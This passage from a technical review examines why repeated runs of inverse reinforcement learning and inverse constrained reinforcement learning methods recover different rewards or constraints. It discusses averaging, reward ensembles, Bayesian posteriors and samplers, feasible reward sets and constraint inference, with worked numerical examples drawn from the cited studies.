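| No limit | 0 | 0.38 | 2.61 | 6.15 |

The last row is the same as for the sum-of-squares penalty, which selects $\mu$ in a single run. Averaging five runs removes more than half of the error if the true reward is myopic, but about a tenth if it depends only on the state.

Averaging rewards over runs could improve agreement in a real application. The rewards from two runs of Kim and colleagues' method correlated at about 0.80 on the street task. If the differences between runs are independent noise of equal size, two averages of five runs each should correlate at about 0.95. Checking this would take ten runs for each participant.

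### Differences in scale and imperfect fits

The averaging argument assumes that every run uses the same $\lambda$, which fixes the scale of the reward. If one run returns the myopic reward and another returns twice that reward, the average is 1.5 times the myopic reward. The agent then leaves A 89% of the time instead of 80%. If a method leaves the scale free, a run that happens to return large rewards can dominate the average.

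Potential shaping changes a reward's standard deviation, so dividing each reward by its own standard deviation can make rewards that produced the same policy produce different ones. The standard deviation is 0.69 for the myopic reward and 1.02 for the destination reward. Both rewards produce an 80% policy before the division, but afterwards the myopic reward produces an 88% policy and the destination reward an 80% policy. It is safer to measure each reward's scale after canonicalisation, which removes the shaping, and then divide the original reward by that scale. Rescaling is unnecessary if all the runs already use the same $\lambda$.

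Imperfect fits cause a different problem, because runs may then fit different policies and the average reward contains the average of those policies' log-probabilities. This has little effect when the policies are similar, but it can make the average reward badly wrong when they are not.

Suppose a cyclist passes a tree on the left or the right equally often and stops 9% of the time. One run learns to go left 90% of the time, stop 9% and go right 1%. Another run learns the same policy with the left and right percentages swapped, and the two agree everywhere else. Under the average of the two runs' rewards, the agent stops 32% of the time, compared with 9% for the cyclist and each run's policy. Adversarial methods may be prone to this if different seeds settle on different behaviours. An experimenter should therefore check the policy that the average reward produces, even if every separate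 run looked acceptable.

When the rewards are neural networks, it is important to average their outputs rather than their weights. Two networks can represent the same reward with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units.

### The squat-to-stand study

In *Inferring Cost Functions Using Reward Parameter Search and Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Arditi, Kunavar and colleagues averaged runs to deal with a noisy inner loop. They recorded people standing up from a squat while a device pulled them backwards, to infer how much each person cared about effort. They measured effort by joint torque.

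They simulated a body with three joints and gave it a reward for height minus a penalty for torque, with further terms for finishing quickly or failing. They tried seven weights for the torque penalty, from 0.1 to 16, and trained 20 policies for each weight (140 in total) with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged the ten highest-scoring trajectories from each policy, then averaged the results over the 20 policies for each weight. For each person, they looked for the weight whose average trajectory was most similar to that person's.

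A heavier torque penalty should reduce torque and widen the path of the body's centre of mass. The averages over 20 policies followed this pattern, but the best single trials did not. For example, the best trial with a weight of 0.5 had a wider path than the best trial with a weight of 1. An analyst who kept only the highest-scoring run for each weight could therefore have inferred the wrong weight for a participant.

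Arditi and colleagues averaged paths rather than rewards, so their study shows that averaging helps with inner-loop noise but doesn't test averaging recovered rewards. They ran only one batch of 20 policies per weight, so we don't know whether a second batch would have given each participant the same weight. The participants' true weights are also unknown. Some participants' paths were wider than any in the simulation, perhaps because the simulated body had fewer joints or the range of weights was too narrow.

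### Reward ensembles

A *reward ensemble* combines the outputs of several reward models, usually by averaging them. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate uncertainty in the reward models used to train language models on human feedback. The simplest kind consists of copies of one model trained with different random seeds, and sometimes also on different resamples of the dataset.

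McKinney and colleagues tested retraining in a two-room grid, where averaging the outputs of five networks prevented the failures that occurred with single networks. They trained each network on a resampled dataset and normalised its outputs before averaging. The ensemble made little difference to the policies trained during reward learning.

Averaging shrinks the accidental high rewards in rarely visited squares, because different networks make these errors in different places. For example, suppose the errors on 50 unvisited squares are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected largest error is then about 2.2 for a single network but only 1.0 for the average of five. If the inner room has a reward of 1.5, a policy trained on a single network will often go to a worthless square instead, whereas one trained on the average usually won't.

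This is encouraging for IRL, where demonstrations also leave large areas without data. But the networks learned from preferences between trajectories, and the environment was very small. McKinney and colleagues warn that the benefit may not carry over to larger problems.

The benefit also depends on the members making different errors. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance by only 40%, and adding more members can never reduce it by more than half. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) reports that members of an ensemble can become more alike as training continues. Its method tests each member on new preferences before every round of retraining and resets those that perform poorly, which helps keep the members different.

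## Reporting a distribution or a set of rewards

Selection rules and averaging both produce a single reward, which hides how many others fit the same demonstrations. A method can instead return every reward that fits, or a probability distribution over rewards. Two careful runs should then give the same result, because neither has to pick one reward from many that fit equally well.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

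Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat demonstrations as evidence about an unknown reward. The analyst first states a prior $P(R)$, the probability of each reward before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R|D)=\frac{P(D|R)\,P(R)}{P(D)},\qquad P(D|R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

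Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value under $R$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. The entropy-regularised demonstrator is slightly different because it expects to keep acting randomly, but potential shaping doesn't change how either demonstrator chooses actions.

If stop signs are the only feature and $\alpha=1$, a reward of −0.5 per stop sign gives the ring road a probability of 73%. The commuter's ten trips, eight of them on the ring road, then have a probability of 0.73⁸ × 0.27². A reward of −0.4 makes the trips 16% less probable, so if the prior is uniform, the posterior is also 16% lower at −0.4 than at −0.5.

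The denominator $P(D)$ adds up the numerator over all possible rewards, which is usually too hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, needs only the ratio between two posteriors, so $P(D)$ cancels:

1. Start at a random point on a grid of possible rewards and find the optimal policy there.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
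4. Divide the proposal's posterior by the current reward's. Move if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The sampler accepts a proposed move from −0.5 per stop sign to −0.4 with probability 84%, and it always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the recorded rewards are a sample from the posterior.

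Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided the largest possible reward shrinks as the number of states grows. They argue that rescaling the rewards afterwards removes this restriction. But if $\alpha$ stays the same, the tiny rewards describe a demonstrator who barely distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and if $\alpha$ grows to compensate, the bound becomes exponential.

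### What more demonstrations cannot narrow

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses *contraction* to mean that a posterior concentrates at the true value as data accumulate. A posterior over rewards contracts only in the directions of reward space that the demonstrations constrain.

Suppose the commuter's reward includes minutes again, and the prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trips provide information only about how much better the ring road is, which is −2 times the stop-sign weight plus 4 times the minute weight. They provide none about twice the stop-sign weight plus the minute weight, so the standard deviation of that combination stays at 2.24 however many trips are observed.

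| Recorded trips (80% on the ring road) | Standard deviation, stop-sign weight | Standard deviation, minute weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

After the first ten trips, more trips can narrow the posterior very little. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states the general rule that once we know the part of the model that the data measure, the posterior for the rest equals the prior, whatever the data.

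Gustafson adds that we can still learn something indirectly from data if the prior links the two parts. Suppose the prior rules out positive weights, because nobody likes stop signs or long drives. The 80% figure then implies that the stop-sign weight is −0.69 or lower, and that the commuter dislikes a stop sign more than two minutes of driving. Observing ten thousand more trips would barely tighten these bounds.

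The prior also has to be a proper probability distribution. For an analyst who doesn't want to limit the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior, which gives every reward the same weight, however large it is. According to a theorem in *The Bayesian Way* (2025), the posterior is proper only if the prior is proper in the directions that the data leave free. Raising every reward by the same amount is one such direction, so the flat prior fails this condition. A sampler would keep drifting in that direction, and two runs would never settle on the same answer.

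An analyst who partly believes a restriction, such as a state-only reward, can give it some prior probability instead of imposing it. Gustafson tested this on estimates of HIV prevalence when some test results are missing. He gave a 50% probability to the standard assumption that results go missing at random. With unlimited data, this reduced the typical error by 16% when the assumption held half the time and increased it by 12% when the assumption never held.

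### Why two runs should agree, and why they may not

The posterior over rewards depends only on the prior, the demonstrations and the model of the demonstrator. The random seed affects only which samples are drawn, and a long enough sampling run approximates the same distribution from any starting point.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether two samplers gave the same posterior on a 3-by-3 grid. Their own sampler, ValueWalk, proposes action values and calculates the reward from them. This takes much less computation than finding the optimal policy for each proposed reward, as PolicyWalk does. The two samplers' distributions did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. This is good evidence that the posterior doesn't depend on how one samples it, although the grid was tiny.

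The same test shows why it helps to report the rewards jointly. The expert walked to a goal with a reward of 10, but the posterior also allowed a mildly negative reward there, because an expert might hurry to the exit to escape worse squares. Separate ranges for each square would not show that the goal's reward could be negative only if other squares' rewards were negative too.

Runs disagree again if they stop before covering the posterior. In the commuter's case, the plausible pairs of weights form a long, thin ridge. A random walk's steps can only be about as long as the ridge is wide, and it needs about $n^2$ steps to travel $n$ step lengths. With ten demonstrated trips, travelling one standard deviation along the ridge takes a few dozen steps. With 10,000 trips, the ridge is much thinner and it takes about 30,000. More demonstrations therefore make a simple sampler less reproducible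 unless it also runs for longer.

Better samplers reduce the time needed to sample rewards. On a 12-by-12 grid, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds. At those speeds, a thousand samples would take 68 hours with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk.

*Variational inference* is even faster. It fits a distribution from a simple family, often a normal one, by adjusting the parameters until the distribution is close to the posterior. Suppose a program uses independent normal distributions for the commuter's two weights. The data rule out most pairs of weights off the ridge, and an independent distribution can avoid those pairs only by being very narrow. With 10,000 trips, the best fit gives the stop-sign weight a standard deviation of about 0.01, but the correct figure is 0.89.

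The narrow distribution may also be in a different place in each run. The program has to take small steps because the objective is steep across the ridge, and these steps hardly move it along the ridge. After 3,200 steps of gradient descent, a run that started with both weights at 0 would be centred on −0.14 per stop sign, and one that started at −1 would be centred on −1.22. The reported uncertainty would be about 0.01 in each case.

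A real method, AVRIL, shows the same overconfidence. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, which learns a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single estimate of the action values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, and AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. The 2026 paper's own variational method, QVIRL, models how the action values vary together, and its intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. ValueWalk's intervals contained it in 89%.

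Every seed had its own grid, so the test doesn't show how similar the distributions from repeated runs on one grid would be.

### Stochastic IRL

Ju and Chang (2019), in *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also return a distribution but don't derive it from Bayes' rule. Their method draws several sets of reward weights and improves each one with a few steps of maximum-entropy IRL on a random selection of at least 95% of the demonstrations. It then fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the improved weights, draws new weights from the mixture, and repeats.

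Ju and Chang tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects with 200 demonstrations. With a neural-network reward, the mean of the fitted distribution gave a policy whose value was 11.3 below that of the optimal policy, compared with 31.1 below for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with a network. Four rewards drawn from the distribution looked different from each other, but their policies were each only about 10 below optimal. However, Ju and Chang kept only draws that lost little value under the true reward, a filter that nobody could apply in practice.

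The fitted distribution may itself differ between runs. The improvement steps don't move the weights in directions that the data don't constrain, so the spread in those directions comes from the random starting distribution and random sampling. Ju and Chang did not compare distributions from different runs.

### Rewards that are themselves random

A Bayesian posterior usually describes uncertainty about a fixed reward. *Distributional IRL* instead assumes that the same action in the same state can bring a different reward each time. Suppose one feeder always gives a mouse one drop of juice and another gives two drops half the time. Even if we knew exactly how both feeders worked, with no uncertainty left in the posterior, the second feeder's reward would still be random.

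*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) infers this randomness from how demonstrators respond to risk. Most IRL methods compare average returns, so they cannot distinguish the two feeders. This method compares whole distributions of returns, adjusting the reward distributions until the expert's returns are at least as good as the learned policy's at every level, from the unluckiest outcomes to the luckiest.

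In one test on a 5-by-5 grid, a risk-averse agent went to a goal with a reliable reward in nine of ten demonstrations and to a goal with a random reward in the remaining one. The method recovered high average rewards at both goals and a high variance at the goal with the random reward. Bayesian IRL, which models a fixed reward, missed the variance.

Random rewards add to the ambiguity, since a demonstrator may avoid a goal because its reward is unreliable or low on average. The method can distinguish these explanations only by assuming how risk-averse the demonstrator is. Wu and colleagues say that the method recovers a reward distribution compatible with the data and the chosen prior, but they don't claim that this distribution is unique.

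### Estimating the feasible reward set

An analyst who doesn't trust any prior can report the feasible reward set as a list of inequalities that a reward must satisfy. Two exact runs with the same demonstrations and transitions produce the same inequalities.

The set still has to be estimated from limited data. Suppose an agent in state A receives a reward of −1 for each attempt to reach B, where it collects a reward of $x$ at every step. Attempts succeed half the time, and the discount factor is 0.5. An optimal agent keeps trying only if $x$ is at least 2, so the feasible set is every $x$ from 2 upwards. An analyst who sees four successes in ten attempts will estimate the boundary at 2.5, and one who sees six will estimate it at 1.67. With a thousand attempts, the error is typically about 0.06. More data make the estimated boundary more precise but never rule out a larger $x$.

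Guarantees for this kind of estimate bound the distance between the estimated set and the true set of feasible rewards. This distance is small only if every reward in each set is close to some reward in the other. Metelli and colleagues worked out in 2021 and 2023 how many samples such guarantees require.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The usual definition of the feasible set requires an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with several imperfect ones. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A reward $r$ is feasible if, for every $k$,

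$$\max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k$$

Here $d_k$ lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state-action pair, and $d$ ranges over all such lists that a policy could produce. The rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator would fall short by more than the declared limit under some reward in the current set. If the limit is small enough, visiting new state-action pairs guarantees this. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, a reward of 0.01 on each of the 100 old pairs and zero elsewhere was feasible before. The new demonstrator falls short by 0.002 under that reward, so any limit below 0.002 excludes it and shrinks the set.

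Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove two bounds on how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any reward left in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint is tight enough to exclude it. This doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it is hard to check without knowing the true reward.

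The constraints can allow both the true reward and its opposite. Suppose a town has two junctions, and at each one a driver can take a shortcut or the main road. One driver knows only the first shortcut and another knows only the second. The true reward is 0.5 for each shortcut and 0 for each main road, and each junction accounts for half of the driver's time. Both drivers therefore average 0.25 less than the best possible reward, and the analyst correctly sets this as the limit. The opposite reward, 0.5 for each main road and 0 for each shortcut, is also feasible, because each driver would still take the better road at one junction and the worse road at the other, and so fall short by the same 0.25.

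Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose one reward from the set by adding a baseline policy that the analyst believes is much worse than the demonstrators. They select the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average score and the baseline's. In the example, the baseline could be a driver who knows neither shortcut. The rule then selects the true reward, with no ties. If the analyst had declared a looser limit of 0.5, any split of the reward between the two shortcuts would tie, and runs with different solvers could return different rewards.

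The tests used 20-by-20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts, called portals. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
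| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because no demonstrator there is close to optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improves, since it fits the most frequent behaviour, including the mistakes. A constant reward would score 0, the best possible value on this measure, but the selection rule excludes constant rewards whenever a better one is feasible.

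The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of up to five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" for the others. The trained model had to score a perfect answer higher than one with a single wrong tool. Over ten runs, it did so an average of 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

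Both comparisons give the new method some advantage, because it received an example of bad behaviour and the maximum-entropy method didn't. The results also provide little evidence about variance across runs, because the grid averages cover different maps and the language-model test measured only accuracy. In practice, an analyst may not know the demonstrators' limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

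### Choosing a policy from many rewards

An agent can use a distribution or a set of rewards to decide whether to act. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that asks for more demonstrations while its posterior leaves too much doubt about the right policy, as it did when the first demonstrations were ambiguous.

If the agent has to act, the simplest choice is the policy with the highest average value over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value equals its value under the mean reward.

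A more cautious user can choose the policy that does best under the worst reward in the set. However, feasible rewards may differ by a constant that doesn't affect any decision but does affect which reward looks worst. It is therefore safer to compare losses, meaning how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the same reward.

In the commuter's new town, always taking the long route loses nothing under the first of the two rewards recovered earlier and 1.86 under the second. Always taking the short route loses 2.94 under the first and nothing under the second. The most cautious policy takes the long route on 61% of trips and loses 1.14 on average under either reward. If the two rewards are equally likely, always taking the long route has an expected loss of 0.93. Compared with that, the cautious policy reduces the worst-case loss from 1.86 to 1.14 but raises the expected loss by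 0.21 per trip.

If the set contained every pair of weights that fits the old trips, the possible loss would be unlimited under every policy. Being cautious therefore requires limiting the size of the rewards, and that limit largely determines the answer.

Bajgar and colleagues measured how much return a milder kind of caution loses on their 100 random grids. Their cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior instead of the return under the single worst reward. Returns in the table are measured under the true reward and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's sample as the posterior.

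| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Average over worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, best on average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, best on average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, best on average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

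With ValueWalk's accurate posterior, caution lowered the average score by 4.4 points and raised worst-case scores by 2.2. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised worst-case scores by only 0.7, probably because QVIRL is less accurate for unlikely rewards than for typical ones. Both worst-case gains are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. Caution improved AVRIL on every measure, but AVRIL's ordinary policy was worse than acting at random, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

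The truly optimal policy did badly in the worst cases because it crossed squares that the expert never visited. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the posterior allowed negative rewards on the others. A cautious agent avoids unvisited squares, so it misses any good routes through them.

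## Variation in recovered constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the reward as known, which avoids much of the ambiguity of IRL. Two runs on the same demonstrations can still return different constraints.

### Three explanations for one detour

Suppose a warehouse floor has two rows of four squares. A worker starts at the bottom left and walks to the exit at the bottom right. Call the two squares between them P and Q, from left to right. Each move has a reward of −1. The direct route through P and Q takes three moves, but the worker always goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes five.

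Any of the explanations in this table would account for the detour.

| Explanation | Total reward, direct route | Total reward, top row | If boxes block the square above P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is off limits | – | −5 | The worker cannot reach the exit |
| Entering P costs an extra 3 | −6 | −5 | The worker crosses P if the exit is worth more than 6 |
| Moves into the top row cost 0.2 instead of 1 | −3 | −1.8 | The worker crosses P if the exit is worth more than 3 |

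The last explanation changes the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, and that ICRL methods narrow them down by treating the reward as known. If we know that every move has a reward of −1, a preference for the top row can't explain the detour.

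If that assumption is wrong and the worker just likes the top row, every run may wrongly identify P as dangerous. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that doesn't need a known reward because it infers both a reward for the task and a constraint that applies across tasks. But the demonstrations show only the combined effect of the two, so how the method divides that effect between them depends on its other assumptions.

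### The smallest sufficient constraint

Even with a known reward, a method could always explain the demonstrations by forbidding everything the demonstrator never did, but such a constraint would be useless for any other task. ICRL methods therefore usually look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. Like the penalties on reward size, this rule selects among solutions that fit the demonstrations.

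Liu and colleagues describe an early version by Scobee and Sastry, which forbids states one at a time, selecting those whose removal rules out the most probable high-reward routes that the demonstrator didn't take.

This kind of rule can produce a tie. Suppose the worker never moves left, which leaves eight possible routes, and chooses among them according to the maximum entropy model, which makes better routes more likely. Without a constraint, the worker takes the top row on 7% of trips. Forbidding P leaves two routes of five moves each, which raises the figure to 50%. Forbidding Q instead also raises it to 50%, and forbidding both raises it to 100%.

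Now suppose the method subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each forbidden square. With one observed trip, it forbids only one square. P and Q score the same, so which one it forbids may depend on which the program checks first. With two observed trips along the top row, it forbids both squares.

More trips help here because a worker who was free to enter Q would sometimes do so. They help much less in determining whether a square is forbidden or just heavily penalized. If P and Q each carried an extra penalty of 10, the worker would enter one of them only about once in 11,000 trips.

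*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives exact conditions for a cost function to fit the demonstrator. They depend on each action's total cost, which is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the demonstrator's policy. In any given state, all the actions the demonstrator uses must have the same total cost. An unused action must have a higher total cost than these if and only if it would earn more reward.

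These conditions don't determine how much a forbidden action costs. This doesn't matter for a *hard constraint*, which allows no cost at all and so rules out an action whether its cost is 0.1 or 100. It does matter for a *soft constraint*, which lets the agent incur cost up to a budget.

### Three nested optimisations

ICRL has one more level of optimisation than ordinary IRL. Its objective is

$$\max_c\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;\left[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\right]$$

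Here $r$ is the known reward, $c$ is the cost function to be inferred, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under the policy $\pi$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of cost relative to reward.

The innermost of three nested steps trains a policy to maximise reward minus the cost multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier. The middle step raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds its cost limit. The outer step raises the cost of states the policy visits and lowers the cost of states the demonstrator visits. Training usually stops each inner step before it converges, so errors carry over from one level to the next.

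The policy introduces the same randomness as the inner loop of ordinary IRL, but here a bad policy can cause lasting errors. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes how a poorly trained policy visits harmless states that the demonstrator never visited, the method marks those states as forbidden, and the next policy is even worse because it has to avoid them.

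The Lagrange multiplier on the cost adds variation because it depends on how often earlier policies broke the constraint. Two runs can also divide the same penalty differently between the multiplier and the cost. In the warehouse, a cost of 1 at P with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1, so comparing the raw costs would exaggerate the disagreement between runs.

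Peng and Billard found that the penalty weight can make two equally good constraints look very different. The original work on ICRL with neural networks, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared its method, MECL, with a simple classifier on HalfCheetah. It concluded from the higher reward of MECL's policies that MECL had learned better constraints. Peng and Billard reran the experiment, compared the learned constraints directly, and found them about equally accurate.

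The difference came from states that both the policy and the demonstrator visited. MECL gave these states no cost, while the classifier gave them a cost of about 0.5. Because the budget was zero, the classifier's penalty weight kept rising and its policy became too cautious. When Peng and Billard counted only states that the classifier labelled clearly infeasible, the penalty weight levelled off and the reward rose to match MECL's. An experimenter who measures variation only by policy returns could therefore mistake differences in the penalty weight for differences in the constraint.

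The cost function in the outer step is usually a neural network, so it also depends on its initial weights and the samples drawn to train it.

### Folding the constraint into a reward

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the middle step is often unnecessary. It can be skipped when the allowed cost functions form a *convex cone*, which here means that if $c$ is allowed, so is $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda\ge0$.

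Removing the Lagrange multiplier doesn't change the problem's maximum. The maximum can't rise, because removing the multiplier is the same as fixing it at 1. It can't fall either, because the product of any cost function and multiplier in the original problem is also an allowed cost function. ICRL then becomes ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

A network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 doesn't meet the condition. In the warehouse, costs of 1 at both P and Q would only make the direct route tie with the top row, so the method would still need a multiplier above 1 on those costs to explain the detour.

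Removing the limit on costs can make training unstable, so Hugessen and colleagues tested several modifications:

- **Bounded costs.** The basic version clips costs to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. Clipping technically breaks the cone condition, and the network can stop learning where its output is outside the range.
- **A penalty on expert states.** This replaces clipping. It penalises the squared cost of states in the demonstrations, which should be zero if the demonstrator is safe, and leaves costs elsewhere free to grow.
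- **Separate critics.** A critic is a network that estimates the value of actions. One critic learns the fixed reward and another learns the changing cost.
- **Last-layer resets.** Training periodically resets the last layer of a network so that early experience, from before the method had learned the constraint, has less influence.

They tested these on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on how far the robot could move in one direction. They ran five seeds per robot and measured the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation.

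Averaged over the robots, the basic version had fewer violations than MECL and usually collected more reward, though the difference in reward was not always statistically significant. The version with the expert-state penalty, separate critics and resets collected significantly more reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of them. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the penalty. Neither separate critics nor resets helped alone, and the two together helped only slightly.

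The results for individual robots were much less clear. Every method, including MECL, varied considerably between seeds. On two of the five robots, the 95% confidence intervals of all the new versions overlapped MECL's for both measures. The full version also varied widely on HalfCheetah when some demonstrations broke the constraint. Its average reward was higher than MECL's when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations were unsafe, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

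Hugessen and colleagues say that reducing this variance should be a priority. Removing an optimisation level evidently didn't make the runs consistent. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from MECL's, which may account for some of the improvement. They report the spread in rewards and violations, which doesn't show how much the learned cost functions differed.

### What folding can lose

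Yue and colleagues compare ICRL with this simpler approach, which they call inverse reward correction. It learns a correction to add to the known reward. They prove upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs for a given accuracy, and the bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that ICRL needs more data, but reward correction also learned faster in their experiments.

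Their main objection is that a correction may be too small in a new environment. They illustrate this with a grid of two columns and five rows. An agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward of 10 at the top left. The discount factor is 0.7. A forbidden square lies halfway up the left column, so the demonstrator goes around it through the right column.

Just below the forbidden square, going straight up is worth 4.9 without a correction and turning right is worth 2.4. A correction of −3 lowers the value of going up to 1.9, which reproduces the detour. If the reward at the top doubles to 20, going up is worth 6.8 with the correction and turning right is worth 4.8, so the agent enters the forbidden square. Yue and colleagues also make some moves unreliable in their version, which lowers the value of turning right to about 4.0.

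Differences between runs therefore become important, even though they were harmless in the original grid. Any correction below about −2.5 reproduces the demonstrations, so runs that return −3 and −6 both match the demonstrator perfectly. When the reward doubles, only the −6 correction keeps the agent out of the square. A hard constraint would keep it out with either reward.

The tests of both approaches used four 7-by-7 grids with three seeds. The new environments had larger rewards and twice as many random moves. Policies trained with the transferred corrections entered forbidden squares, while those trained with the transferred constraints learned to avoid them. In a further test with a soft constraint, the correction kept the agent safe when the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.4, but failed at 1.6. The constraint kept it safe up to 2, the highest value tested.

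Hugessen and colleagues argue that folding loses nothing, because the learned function can still serve as a constraint in a new task if the agent finds a new weight for it. In the two-column grid, the correction of −3 corresponds to a cost of 3, and any weight above about 1.67 would restore the detour. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how to reuse the learned function. Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward unchanged, whereas Hugessen and colleagues would adjust its weight.

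Adjusting the penalty weight should solve the problem when the cost function is accurate. But a higher penalty weight also magnifies any small costs the network has mistakenly assigned to safe states. With a budget of zero, these errors can make the penalty weight rise indefinitely, as happened with the classifier on HalfCheetah.

Soft constraints can also fail, even when the method learns them separately from the reward. In another example from Yue and colleagues, entering a square has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring discounting. An inferred cost of 0.85 is also over the budget, so it explains why the demonstrator stays out. If the move into the square later succeeds only 90% of the time, its expected cost is 0.9 under the true function, which is still over the budget, but 0.765 under the inferred one, which is within it. The move would therefore be allowed after a run that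 inferred 0.85 but not after one that inferred 1.

### Positive-unlabelled learning with memory

Peng and Billard tried to make the cost function more reliable. Their method labels every state in the demonstrations as safe but leaves the states its own policy visits unlabelled, because a route that breaks the constraint usually also passes through many safe states.

The method first trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the safe states in the combined data come from the demonstrations, and that this fraction is the same everywhere. Then

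$$\Pr(\text{demonstrated}\mid s)=f\cdot\Pr(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

A state is therefore more likely safe than not if the classifier's output is above $0.5f$, rather than above 0.5. For example, if $f$ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. A state with an output of 0.3 has a 75% chance of being safe, but it would be forbidden under the usual threshold of 0.5.

The assumption about $f$ is strong because it requires the policy and the demonstrator to behave similarly outside the forbidden region. A safe state that only the policy visits will look forbidden. To limit the damage from bad policies, the method also keeps only trajectories that earn about as much reward as the demonstrations or more.

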